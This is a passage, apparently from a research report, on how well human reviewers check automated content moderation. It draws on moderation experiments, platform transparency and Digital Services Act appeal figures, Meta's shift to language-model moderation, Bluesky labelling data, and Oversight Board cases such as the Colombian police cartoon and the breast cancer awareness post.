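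However, the method is hard to use in an ordinary moderation queue. Moderators know that software or a user has flagged nearly everything they see, so they have reason to suspect a post even when its score is hidden. A platform could mix in posts that nobody flagged, which would make a post's presence in the queue weaker evidence that it breaks the rules. Reviewing these extra posts would take time, but they could also serve as the sample of content left up that an audit needs.

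### Experiments on moderation

In most of these experiments, people check individual outputs. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, tested whether people could instead decide in advance when to trust a classifier. In conditional delegation, a person writes rules that define where the software may act, such as trusting the classifier when it marks a comment as toxic and the comment contains a particular word.

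Lai and colleagues recruited 240 online workers and did not require experience in moderation. The workers could search for a word, read comments containing it and, in most groups, see how the classifier had labelled those comments. Some worked with comments from Wikipedia, the source of the classifier's training data, and others with comments from Reddit. A comparison group wrote simpler rules that reported every comment containing a chosen word, much as volunteer moderators on Reddit already do.

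The main measure was precision, the share of reported comments that were toxic. On both sites, the workers' rules made the classifier more precise than it was alone. On Wikipedia, delegation also beat the simpler word rules, so people and software together did better than either alone. Delegation did not beat the word rules on Reddit, where the classifier was much weaker. Even at a confidence threshold of 0.93, about two in five of its reports there were false alarms.

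Some workers also saw a list of the words the classifier relied on most. The list helped them write rules faster, but on Reddit their rules as a set were less precise than the simpler word rules. The list seems to have led them to choose a common swear word that Reddit users often use harmlessly. Workers said they were fairly confident in their rules, and nobody had shown them the classifier's accuracy.

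The experiment matters for choosing the stage at which people should intervene, because its workers helped set the policy instead of judging individual comments. Each worker wrote about ten rules, which the researchers applied to more than 20,000 comments. People with no special training could improve the system this way, but a badly chosen rule affected just as many comments as a good one.

The classifier is now dated, but using a system in a community unlike the one it was trained on is still risky. The experiment also left out toxic comments that the rules did not cover, so it cannot show how much abuse the method would miss.

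Experiments with professional moderators are much rarer. For *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) recruited 25 moderators from Snapchat. Each judged 2,400 English text posts, 800 in each of three formats. The first format showed only the post. The second added the general policy rule that the post supposedly broke. The third marked the relevant words and labelled them, for example as the target of the abuse or as a dehumanising comparison.

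The general rule made no difference to speed. The marked words saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4 per cent of the average time. Among individual moderators, 36 per cent became significantly faster, 52 per cent showed no significant change and 12 per cent became slower. In a survey afterwards, 84 per cent preferred the marked words. Twelve per cent said they ignored the general rule, and 80 per cent said they looked at it only when in doubt.

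The explanations did not significantly change the moderators' accuracy, even when the post was harmless or when a harmful post came with a wrong explanation. Calabrese and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment in which wrong explanations led online workers to change their minds about whether a post was hateful. Professional experience may partly protect moderators from being misled, although the two experiments differed in other ways.

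The benefit could be smaller in practice. The researchers used explanations that people had written and checked, because the best available model produced correct ones only about half the time. They also measured accuracy against labels from online workers, so some of the decisions counted as moderators' mistakes may have been correct. Saving 1.34 seconds per post frees about 22 minutes over 1,000 posts. A manager could let moderators spend that time on harder cases or ask them to process more posts, and the experiment does not show which would happen.

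### Whether overseers correct discrimination

Lawmakers often expect human oversight to prevent discrimination. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this expectation in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the experiment. Each participant made 12 choices in a row, each between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had completed an earlier task, and participants earned more if they chose applicants who had done well on it.

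One group decided without AI. A second received recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. A third used a "generic" system that took both into account and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

Participants were equally likely to follow either system, and they did not follow either very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI.

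The recommendations still changed who got the job or the loan. Without AI, participants tended to favour women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared among participants who used the fair system, but their bias based on nationality did not decrease. Those who used the generic system discriminated against women and Italians. Participants' own preferences affected their choices about equally in all three groups.

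Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the problem was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to accept a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. This is a problem for anyone monitoring reviewers, because professionals who rejected a large share of the recommendations would appear independent in the records, even though the biased system still shifted their decisions toward its bias. An auditor could not detect this from override rates and would have to compare outcomes for different groups, with and without the system.

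Interviews with 13 of the professionals suggest why a warning about discrimination had so little effect. They saw themselves as representing their employer and put the company's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. A platform could provide both, but reviewers may still not challenge a policy they believe their employer wants.

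The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The experiment supports that conclusion for a choice between two short profiles, but it doesn't show what would happen if overseers could interview applicants or obtain new information, as a moderator can when an appeal includes the user's explanation. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring the overrides as well as the AI, which on a platform would mean including the decisions reviewers have reversed in audits.

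### From an experimental session to years of review

Skitka's students worked with the aid for just over an hour, and Calabrese and colleagues' moderators each spent roughly 12 hours on the experimental posts. Neither period is long enough to show how several years of reviewing posts under a quota affects people. Reviewers may get better at spotting a classifier's usual mistakes, or get so used to agreeing with it that they stop checking.

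In the Tech Policy Press commentary *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, a researcher describes her later work on systems that give direct answers. People relied on these systems more over time and then became worse at noticing even obvious errors. Written reasons might also become a less effective check over time. A moderator who writes the same kind of justification every day can reuse a sentence that managers have accepted before, while a student who writes eight justifications has to think of each one.

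Unlike moderators, participants in experiments rarely risk their jobs by disagreeing with the machine too often, and nobody loses an account because of their mistakes. A study of child-welfare screening suggests that real stakes can make people more careful (Gupta 2020, *Research summary*). The screening staff used a tool that sometimes showed wrong risk scores, and they were less likely to follow it when the score was wrong. They were deciding about real families, but they also had other information to consider, whereas a moderator may have only seconds and a single post.

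A large platform could test the remedies over a longer period with its own staff. It could randomly assign some appeals reviewers to write a reason before they see the software's verdict and let others work as usual, then plant known errors in both groups' queues every month for a year. If the first group still caught more errors at the end, the benefit would have lasted through a year of routine work. The platform would need to give that group enough extra time to write, or it would also be testing a heavier workload.

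## What data from running platforms show

### When the reviewers went home

The closest thing to an experiment on whole platforms began in March 2020, when the pandemic forced companies to send many moderators home. Software took over much of their work while people were posting more. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, warned at the time that emergency measures often stay in place after the emergency ends. It now describes automated moderation as a permanent feature of the largest platforms.

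YouTube had normally asked people to check most of the videos its software flagged before removing them. From April to June 2020 it let the software remove many more without that check. The company's transparency reports for 2020 give these figures, rounded here:

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
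| Share of removals appealed | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Videos reinstated after appeal | 41,000 | 160,000 |
| Overturn rate | 25% | 49% |

Users appealed almost the same share of removals in both periods, but YouTube reversed its decisions twice as often in the second. In the next quarter, as YouTube returned more of the work to human reviewers, removals fell to about 7.9 million.

The jump from 25 to 49 per cent reflects the combined effect of three changes at YouTube, so it does not isolate the value of human review. YouTube had fewer reviewers. It also accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, where it preferred wrongful removals to missed harm, and removals in those areas more than tripled. Finally, it put extra staff on appeals, who may have caught mistakes that a busier team would have let stand. The comparison still gives good reason to think that human reviewers had been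 stopping many wrongful removals before they happened.

Facebook's figures show the opposite failure. In August 2020 the company reported that, with fewer reviewers, it had acted on less content about suicide and self-injury on Facebook and Instagram, and on less child nudity and sexual exploitation on Instagram. Instagram acted on 1.3 million suicide and self-injury posts in the first quarter, under 300,000 in the second, and 1.3 million again in the third, when more reviewers were back at work. Because the number fell and recovered with staffing, the loss of reviewers explains it more convincingly than it explains YouTube's overturn rate. Over the same months Facebook more than doubled its removals of hate speech, which it credited to better detection software.

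So losing reviewers led to more wrongful removals where software could act alone, and probably to more missed harm where it needed a person to decide. Facebook's appeals data from those months are of little use for checking this. Appeals fell sharply, but the company said it had often been unable to offer them.

### Shares, error rates and a discrepancy

In the EU, regular reporting under the Digital Services Act has since replaced these occasional glimpses. The eight largest social media platforms filed 630 million statements of reasons in the second half of 2025, according to *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026). The European Commission reports in *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) that 99 per cent of moderation decisions in the EU in the first half of 2025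 applied a platform's own terms rather than a law.

TikTok removed about 104 million items in the EU in the first half of 2026, and software made 94.1 per cent of those removals without human review, according to Social Media Today. The share in the previous half-year was 93.8 per cent. Drecksler (2026), in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*, reports that TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024. The recent removal totals are not directly comparable with the 27.8 million that TikTok (2025) announced for the first half of 2025, because they cover more kinds of content. The 112 million removals in the second half of 2025 included comments for the first time, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*.

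TikTok also reported that 97.6 per cent of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 were "confirmed as correct", as quoted by Social Media Today. An error rate of 2.4 per cent across roughly 105 million automated removals would mean about 2.5 million mistakes in six months.

*DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, an analysis of the official reports, finds that TikTok handled 15.4 million internal complaints in the same period and reversed its decision in 46.2 per cent of them, or about 7.1 million. That is almost three times the number of errors that the 2.4 per cent figure implies. Both figures could be accurate, because complaints can also concern decisions that people made, suspended accounts and posts that TikTok left up, in which case the 2.4 per cent does not cover all of TikTok's moderation mistakes.

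Meta started publishing accuracy figures only recently. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that more than 90 per cent of removals on Facebook and more than 87 per cent on Instagram were correct, which means about one removal in ten was wrong. The same report put mistakes at less than 0.1 per cent of everything people posted, which would still allow up to 200 million wrongful removals in a quarter with 200 billion posts. For the following quarter, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reported a steady mistake rate, except when a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives.

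Meta's measurements depend on the people or systems that label the samples. The company attributes part of an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram to better training for the reviewers who do the labelling. It has also begun using AI to measure how much violating content remains on its platforms. If this AI misses some of the same violations as the AI that removes content, those violations will not be counted.

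Outsiders can check little of this. The statements of reasons in the EU database don't include the posts themselves, so nobody can use them to judge whether a removal was right. Trujillo and colleagues found faults in every platform's reporting, even though the Commission had introduced common templates that July. X submitted almost nothing to the database for the first 56 days of the half-year, and TikTok submitted nothing on 36 days. Earlier studies they cite found that X, Facebook and Instagram reported heavy use of fully automated moderation in one set of documents but not in the other. The figure a researcher finds for a platform's share of automated decisions can therefore depend on which document they use.

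### Reading an overturn rate

In the first two years of the Act's complaint system, users contested 165 million decisions and platforms reversed 30 per cent of them, according to the European Commission. The rate was higher in the second half of 2025, when platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1 per cent of the 45.3 million complaints with a disclosed outcome, according to *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but disclosed no outcomes.

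The rates vary enormously:

| Service | Complaints, second half of 2025 | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |

This rate depends partly on who chooses to complain, as the earlier example of appeals showed, so the analysis is too generous in calling it the closest thing the Act offers to an error rate that platforms calculate themselves. A seller whose income depends on a listing has more reason to contest its removal than someone whose joke was removed from a comment thread. SHEIN's 93.5 per cent therefore covers only contested removals and does not show that nearly all of SHEIN's removals are mistakes.

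YouTube's 9.6 per cent is at least as hard to interpret. YouTube may make fewer mistakes than TikTok, its reviewers may confirm most decisions without looking at them closely, or it may receive more hopeless complaints. YouTube imposed about 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded" complaints in the same six months, which fits the last explanation. But a platform that dismissed good complaints too quickly might also classify many of them as unfounded, and the threat of suspension could discourage other users from complaining.

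A high rate of reversals on appeal may come from careless first decisions, careful review of appeals, or both, and YouTube's figures from 2020 probably reflect both. To tell these causes apart, someone outside the appeals team has to look at the posts again.

### What happens when an outsider looks

The Act's out-of-court bodies do re-examine moderation decisions, but only in a tiny and unusual group of cases. In the second half of 2025, users submitted about one dispute to these bodies for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives the most detailed results. The centre, which handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, Pinterest and Threads, made about 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026.

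| Outcome | Decisions | Share of all | Share of those reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overturned after reviewing the content | 1,714 | 17% | 59% |
| Upheld after reviewing the content | 1,193 | 12% | 41% |
| Default decision for the user | 7,378 | 72% | – |

A default decision means that the platform did not send the content in time, so the centre found for the user without seeing it. Platforms lost 88 per cent of all cases, including defaults, and 59 per cent of those decided on the merits.

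*DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* reports that platforms lost 85.5 per cent of the out-of-court disputes decided in the second half of 2025, but it does not separate out the defaults, so the figure does not measure how often they moderate badly. The same applies to the "more than three-quarters" of decisions that the centre's first report counted as overturned, which MLex's *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned by EU appeals body, report finds* (2025) summarises.

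In the cases it could examine, the centre disagreed with 52 per cent of removals and 63 per cent of decisions to leave a post up. Many of the disputes over posts left up came from organisations that specialise in countering hate speech. Three of them accounted for more than 1,000 reviewed disputes, and the centre sided with them 68 per cent of the time. These groups know the rules and choose their cases, so their success rate is weak evidence about the ordinary post that a platform leaves up. Still, in the centre's judgement, platforms had kept hundreds of posts online that broke their own rules, even after someone had reported them.

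Disputes over suspended accounts fare worst. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes of this kind but obtained the content in fewer than 150, and it overturned the platform's decision in 35 per cent of those. Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 such disputes. Platforms sometimes told the centre they could not find the post that led to the suspension. If a platform cannot find that post, it is hard to see how its own appeals staff could have reviewed it.

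Winning a case may also change nothing, since platforms don't have to comply. The centre told platforms about more than 1,000 decisions in the three organisations' cases and knows of only a handful that they carried out. Its decisions take 65 days on average. They contain no general observations about policy, so they don't directly address the rule behind an error. The centre has begun passing examples to the European Commission and national regulators for their report on systemic risks, which could address those rules indirectly.

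### Meta's move to language models

While these systems for contesting decisions were growing, Meta was changing who makes the initial decisions. In a May 2025 report that WYSU (2025) quotes, the company said it was starting to see language models "operating beyond that of human performance for select policy areas". That December it announced it would need less human review over the next few years. In March 2026 it said it would rely less on outside vendors such as Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

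According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, the Financial Times then found that language models had replaced roughly half of all requests for human review at Meta in 2025, and that the company planned to exceed 90 per cent for some types of content by the end of 2026. The newspaper expected the change to save billions of dollars a year. Meta disputed that cost was the motive and said that in tests since March its models had made 13 per cent fewer errors than people and caught 10 per cent more violations.

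Even if those test results are right, they show only an average, relative change in errors. Suppose reviewers get 10 per cent of decisions wrong. A model with 13 per cent fewer errors gets 8.7 per cent wrong. The average would still be 8.7 per cent if the error rate doubled to 20 per cent in a language that accounts for one decision in twenty and fell to about 8.1 per cent everywhere else. Meta could then truthfully report an improvement even though moderation had become much worse for speakers of that language.

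It is also unclear what counts as an error. Meta says that before it uses a model, it compares the model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. This is a sensible test of whether the model applies the rules as written, but it is less informative when those reviewers are wrong or disagree. The Decoder reports that Meta trained the models on reviewers' past decisions and was replacing Google's Gemini with its own Muse Spark. Meta gave the same two percentages in June and November, so they may describe a model it has since replaced.

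Staff gave a different account. In June, an insider told the Financial Times that the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout. In November, several employees spoke anonymously to the Guardian. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) ("Meta employees warn that AI deletes posts by mistake") reports that they described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two thirds of their people, and software that misread context, especially in languages other than English. They also said it had become much harder for users to reach a person who could reverse a decision. Știrile ProTV's *Avertisment din interiorul Meta* ("Warning from inside Meta") reports that one employee tried several times to raise a problem with a moderation team, only to find that the whole team was gone. This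 is direct evidence that a route for findings, the seventh condition for effective review, can disappear in a reorganisation without anyone deciding to close it.

The cuts alone do not prove that the remaining reviewers are rushed. If a team loses two thirds of its people while software takes half of its cases, each remaining reviewer has 50 per cent more cases. If software takes 90 per cent, each has 70 per cent fewer. The remaining cases should be harder on average, though, so each will need more time.

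Repro Uncensored, an outside group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 incidents on Meta's platforms in 2025. News reports conflict on the figure for the first half of 2026. Arab48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) ("Meta employees warn of AI's growing removal of political content") attributes 657 account removals to Meta, while Infobae reports that 657 covers every platform and Meta's share is 514. The lower figure is more credible because it comes with a breakdown, and it still works out to nearly five times the monthly rate of 2025.

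The rise could partly reflect better reporting, since more people may have learned about the group. Some incidents may also not have been mistakes. Some involved accounts in Brazil that supported President Lula, and Meta says that most of its account removals there followed court orders or election rules. Users were known to have appealed in 296 cases. The group could document a reply in only 98 of those, and it is unknown whether a person wrote any of the replies.

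| Figure | Who produced it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Half of review requests replaced in 2025, with over 90% planned for some content | Financial Times reporting | Which requests, in which languages |
| 13% fewer errors, 10% more violations caught | Meta's internal tests | The method, the definition of an error, the model and results by language |
| Teams cut by half or two thirds | Anonymous employees, through the Guardian | Which teams, and how many cases they now receive |
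| 514 incidents in six months | Repro Uncensored | How many were errors, and whether software caused them |

Meta's claim and its employees' complaints can both be true, because a model can be more accurate than the average reviewer and still make mistakes that nobody is left to correct. *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, by Oversight Board co-chairs Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomes the potential benefits but asks Meta to publish its test results, including how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones, and to accept independent assessment. Publishing the results by language would do more to settle this dispute than further testimony from either side.

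### Inferring human involvement from delay

Researchers have much more data on Bluesky, a social network with about 40 million users, because anyone can download the log of labels that its moderation service attaches to posts. A label such as "rude" or "porn" makes the app hide a post, put a warning on it or just mark it. The log does not record whether software or a person applied the label, so Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, used the time between the post and the label as a clue. They assumed that software applies labels within seconds and that a delay of hours or days means people were probably involved.

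The researchers applied this to about 10.7 million labels from 2025. They also judged for themselves whether each of 1,000 labelled posts was harmful. The table gives both results for six of the labels.

| Label | Median delay | Posts the researchers also judged harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Porn | 5.5 seconds | 100% |
| Graphic media | 4.9 seconds | 80% |
| Self-harm | 10.2 seconds | 92% |
| Rude | 8.4 days | 51% |
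| Threat | 10.8 days | 89% |
| Intolerant | 13.0 days | 67% |

Bluesky's own transparency report largely confirms the inference. It lists "rude", "threat" and "intolerant" as labels that people apply. It also attributes 18 per cent of the "nudity" labels to people, which fits the small share of those labels that arrived weeks late. The "sexual-figurative" label, for sexual artwork, seemed to contradict the method because its median delay was almost 11 days, although Bluesky reported that none of these labels were manual. According to an earlier Bluesky report, moderators mostly applied this label when artists appealed against a wrong automated one.

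However, delay measures how long a post waited, not how long anyone looked at it. A post could wait eight days and then get three seconds of attention. Researchers can therefore use delay to infer that a person probably took part, but not to distinguish a careful review from a nominal one. For that, they would need to know when a moderator opened the post and when the moderator decided.

The researchers agreed with 90 per cent of the automated labels in their sample and 76 per cent of the manual ones. This difference may not mean that people are less accurate than software. Pornography is easier to recognise than rudeness, and most posts labelled "rude" or "intolerant" were replies, which the researchers read without the conversation around them. Bluesky's moderators may have had that context, so some of the disagreement probably arose because the researchers had less information.

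Overall agreement was 83.7 per cent, but the sample contained about equal numbers of each label, while pornography accounts for most labels on Bluesky. Weighting the results by how often each label occurs would raise the figure to about 95 per cent. A platform that publishes one accuracy figure for all its moderation can get a high score from easy, common cases and still do badly on rude or intolerant posts. The same problem could affect TikTok's figure of 97.6 per cent and Meta's of 90 per cent.

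The researchers also checked 1,000 random posts. They judged 27 harmful, of which Bluesky had labelled six, or 22 per cent. With so few harmful posts, the true share could be from about 9 to 42 per cent. Software had applied all six labels, out of ten harmful posts of the kinds it handles. The other 17 would have needed a manual label, and moderators had labelled none of them, most likely because nobody had reported them.

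To find out why the software missed posts, Singh and colleagues rebuilt Bluesky's automated system from code the company published in 2024. An outside image classifier scores each picture on many visual categories, and Bluesky's rules turn some of those scores into labels. For example, a self-harm label requires a score of at least 0.96. The reconstruction reproduced 93 per cent of the real labels in a test, so it is a good approximation, though Bluesky may have changed its rules since.

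The researchers then looked at unlabelled pictures that closely resembled labelled ones and found 36 that they considered harmful. In 22 of these, the classifier detected something, but its score was below the threshold. In the other 14, it gave a high score in a category that Bluesky's rules did not cover. Lowering a threshold or adding a rule might catch these pictures, but would usually also cause more false alarms. Because Bluesky published its code and its log, outsiders could trace the misses to particular settings, which nobody can do with the EU's database.

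### Time, targets and languages

Platforms publish far less about their reviewers than about their removals. The available figures suggest that moderators spend seconds on each post. Dave Willner's moderator who makes a thousand decisions a day would have under 29 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift without breaks, and the Snapchat moderators in the experiment on explanations took about 18 seconds. Those are averages, and a moderator can remove obvious spam much faster to leave time for a difficult post. A quota that counts every decision equally discourages moderators from using the time this way, because in the ten minutes they spend on one hard case they could decide 20 or more easy ones.

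Companies also score reviewers on accuracy, usually by having an auditor repeat a sample of their decisions. In *The Trauma Floor* (2019), an investigation for The Verge, Casey Newton reported that moderators at a Facebook contractor in Phoenix had an accuracy target of 95 per cent. Such a score measures agreement with the auditor. It makes decisions more consistent and can expose a moderator who approves everything. But a moderator who thinks the auditor misreads a dialect loses points for acting on that view, so predicting the auditor's answer is safer than giving their own. Letting moderators contest a score, and having the auditor decide before seeing the moderator's answer, would reduce the pressure to conform.

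The people doing this work often have little power to object. Former moderators in Kenya who worked for Meta's contractors sued after earning as little as $1.50 an hour to view extremely violent material, and they reported post-traumatic stress, according to Știrile ProTV. Even critics like EFF accept that sparing people such material is one of the best arguments for automation. But EFF adds that the workers who label the software's training examples may face much the same conditions.

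Language may be the most serious gap. According to EFF, Meta documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen showed that the company's tools for detecting terrorist content had wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77 per cent of the time. EFF also cites research by the Center for Democracy and Technology that found inconsistent and inaccurate training data in Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, partly because companies had hired few annotators who spoke these languages.

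In small European languages, moderation often fails instead by leaving up posts that break the rules. The Slovak group digiQ went to Appeals Centre Europe over posts that platforms had left up, most of them hate speech in Slovak, and the centre sided with the group in 84 per cent of the disputes it could review. Because digiQ chose the posts, the figure does not estimate how often moderation fails in Slovak, but it does show that clear violations in the language can stay up after being reported.

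Meta says its newer models cover the languages of 98 per cent of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. Its announcement gives no error rate for any of these languages. A model that covers Slovak may still miss a slur that every Slovak speaker would recognise, and Meta would need Slovak-speaking reviewers to detect such errors.

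## Cases in which review of platform decisions succeeded or failed

Individual cases can show who could have prevented a mistake and why that person didn't. Platform statistics show how often companies reverse their decisions, but they rarely include these details. Many of the most detailed cases come from the Oversight Board, which questions Meta about each one and publishes much of what it learns. Meta must follow the Board's ruling on a post but only has to respond to its policy recommendations.

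The Board picks cases that raise wider issues, and journalists pick cases that readers will care about, so neither selection is representative. A case can prove that a kind of failure happens and show how, but not how often. It can also disprove a general claim, such as the claim that successful appeals will lead a platform to correct a bad entry in a matching bank.

### A wrong entry in a matching bank

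In September 2020, during protests in Colombia over a police killing, a Facebook user posted a comment with a cartoon that imitated the national police crest and showed three officers beating a person on the ground. Meta removed the comment 16 months later, according to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022). By then it had received three views and no complaints.

A reviewer had mistakenly added the cartoon to a bank of banned images connected with criminal organisations, and software then removed matching copies from Facebook. Meta told the Board that two reviewers must agree before an image enters a bank of this kind. If staff followed that procedure, a second reviewer made the same mistake.

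Users appealed 215 of the removals and won 210 of the appeals (98 per cent). In each successful appeal, a reviewer decided that the cartoon broke no rule and Meta restored that copy, but the cartoon's entry stayed in the bank.

Because these appeals all concerned the same picture, their success rate was strong evidence that the entry was wrong. If the entry had been right and reviewers, working independently, had mistakenly restored one copy in ten, the chance of the first five appeals all succeeding would have been one in 100,000. Meta therefore had good reason to suspect the entry after a handful of appeals, long before the 210th.

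Meta's systems did detect the problem. The removals and successful appeals triggered an alert to an engineering team at about the time the user's comment came down. When the Board raised the case a month later, nobody had reviewed the entry, and Meta did not indicate when anyone would have. The Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the staff who could judge the cartoon. The seventh condition appears to have failed here because the finding reached people who did not have to act on it.

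Unlike almost everyone else who appealed internally, the user who went to the Board had lost. Meta upheld the removal for a new reason, that the cartoon broke the rule against violence and incitement. It later admitted that both decisions were wrong, even though a record of the appeal would have shown that the company had reconsidered the software's reason.

After the Board selected the case, Meta restored the other copies and cancelled the penalties on users' accounts. It gave the Board the total number of removals but barred it from publishing the figure, arguing that the number did not accurately reflect the quality of its matching systems. The 215 appeals give little idea of the total, which would be 2,150 if one affected user in ten appealed and 21,500 if one in a hundred did.

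The Board asked Meta to re-examine any banked image with many successful appeals, set a time limit for removing wrong entries and publish error rates for each policy. Meta's reply, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, describes an "appeals circuit breaker" that pauses an entry after a small number of successful appeals, provided they are a reasonable share of the total, so that staff can look at it again. For some established banks, teams already pull out entries with high appeal rates within 48 hours.

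A circuit breaker is the right remedy for this failure, and it makes individual appeals useful beyond the posts they restore. But Meta said no single team runs all its banks, so different teams would adopt such measures at their own pace. It also declined to publish error rates for the banks, so outsiders can't easily check whether the remedy works.

### An automated removal during a health campaign

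In October 2020 a user in Brazil posted a picture on Instagram for Pink October, an international breast cancer campaign. The picture contained eight photographs of symptoms, five showing uncovered nipples. Facebook, as Meta was then called, allowed nudity for this purpose, but a classifier removed the post without anyone looking at it. The user appealed. The Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* leaves open whether a person reviewed the appeal, because the company had said that pandemic staffing limited human review. Facebook discovered the mistake only when the Board took up the case, and it restored the post in December, after the campaign had ended.

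The removal notice sent to the user was also misleading. It cited Instagram's guidelines, which didn't list breast cancer awareness as an exception. Facebook's more detailed rules did, and the company said they also applied to Instagram. Anyone who relied on the notice would have concluded that the removal was correct and an appeal was pointless.

The Board and Meta disagreed about why the classifier had failed. The Board believed that the classifier had not recognised the words "breast cancer" in Portuguese. Meta replied that its system does consider such text but cannot allow every picture that contains it, because people add these words to prohibited pictures to evade detection. Meta blamed a shortage of examples, since awareness posts are much rarer than nudity that breaks the rules.

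Meta's explanation is plausible, but the Board could not test it independently. An outside reviewer can often see that a decision was wrong but depends on the company to find the cause. Meta usually requires software that removes posts automatically to be at least as accurate as human reviewers. That standard did not prevent the error, because average accuracy can hide poor results on an uncommon kind of post.

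This time the finding reached the people who could change the system. In July 2021 Meta introduced better detection of text about breast cancer. Over 30 days in early 2023, more than two years after a ruling on one picture, the change helped send human reviewers 2,500 more posts that software would previously have removed, according to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*. That is about 80 posts a day, though reviewers may still have removed some of them.

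The Oversight Board also asked for continuous audits of a representative sample of automated removals, which would find such errors without waiting for someone to appeal. It returned to that recommendation three years later in *Breast Self Exam* (2024), a decision on a similar post. A company can fix one classifier error more easily than it can commit to looking for errors it doesn't yet know about.

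### An appeal that software closed

In September 2020 an Instagram user posted a cartoon meme with false claims that cast doubt on the Holocaust. A month later Meta explicitly banned Holocaust denial, but the post stayed up until the Oversight Board selected the case in 2023. Users had reported the post six times, according to the Board's *Holocaust Denial* (2024). Software handled four of the reports, either finding no violation or closing the report under a policy that Meta had introduced when the pandemic reduced its staff. Human reviewers considered the other two and left the post up both times, once just before the ban and once in May 2023.

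The user who made the report in May 2023 appealed, and software closed the appeal under the same pandemic policy, more than three years after the pandemic began. The user received a decision, but no person reviewed the appeal, so none of the seven conditions could apply.

No one can say why the reviewer in May 2023 missed a clear violation, because Meta does not require front-line reviewers to record why they leave a post up. The reviewer may have had too little time, not known the rule or taken the cartoon for a joke. More staff would help with the first problem and better training with the other two. Asking reviewers for their reasons in a random sample of such decisions would give managers some idea of which remedy they need.

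Meta also could not tell the Board how accurately it enforced the ban on Holocaust denial, because its reviewers labelled such posts only as "hate speech". Meta responded in *Holocaust Denial Post* that using one label for all harmful stereotypes makes its classifiers work better. That may well be true, but a broad label can also hide a failure to enforce one part of a policy. Meta agreed to analyse Holocaust denial separately and share the results with the Board.

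Meta's answer about automatic closure was less reassuring. It said it no longer used automation to make up for pandemic staff shortages. It had changed the closing system's settings but kept the internal COVID-19 label, which was hard to remove. When this system decides an appeal, users are now told that it is a standard decision by Meta's technology, instead of seeing a message about the pandemic. Software therefore went on deciding some appeals after Meta withdrew the emergency explanation, much as EFF had feared in 2020.

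Users still complain that even appeals seem to involve no human oversight, as Meta's Oversight Board noted in a 2026 case about account bans (Engadget, *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*). These are impressions, since users cannot see who decided. In a paper on automation, the Oversight Board (2024) argued that platforms should tell people whether a human or a machine removed their post. Extending that duty to appeals would let users know whether a human had reviewed their case.

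### A reviewer who confirmed the mistake

Human review can fail even when a person looks at the material. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. His phone copied the photos to Google's servers, where a classifier flagged them as possible child sexual abuse. Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times in 2022 that a human reviewer had examined the material before Google closed the father's account and reported him. The police investigated and found that no crime had occurred, but Google refused to restore the account.

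The pictures were new, so no earlier human decision about them was stored in a hash bank. The classifier and the reviewer both had to infer what they meant. Google told the newspaper that its reviewers had not seen a rash or redness. Any reviewer who had only the pictures could not see the crucial evidence, the nurse's request, and so lacked the information that the third condition requires.

The incentives probably also favored confirming flags. American law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material they find, and a reviewer who dismisses a real case may leave a child in danger, while wrongly confirming a flag harms someone the reviewer will never hear from. The legal duty and the danger to children are good reasons to report doubtful material quickly, but they don't justify a permanent ban after the police have cleared the user.

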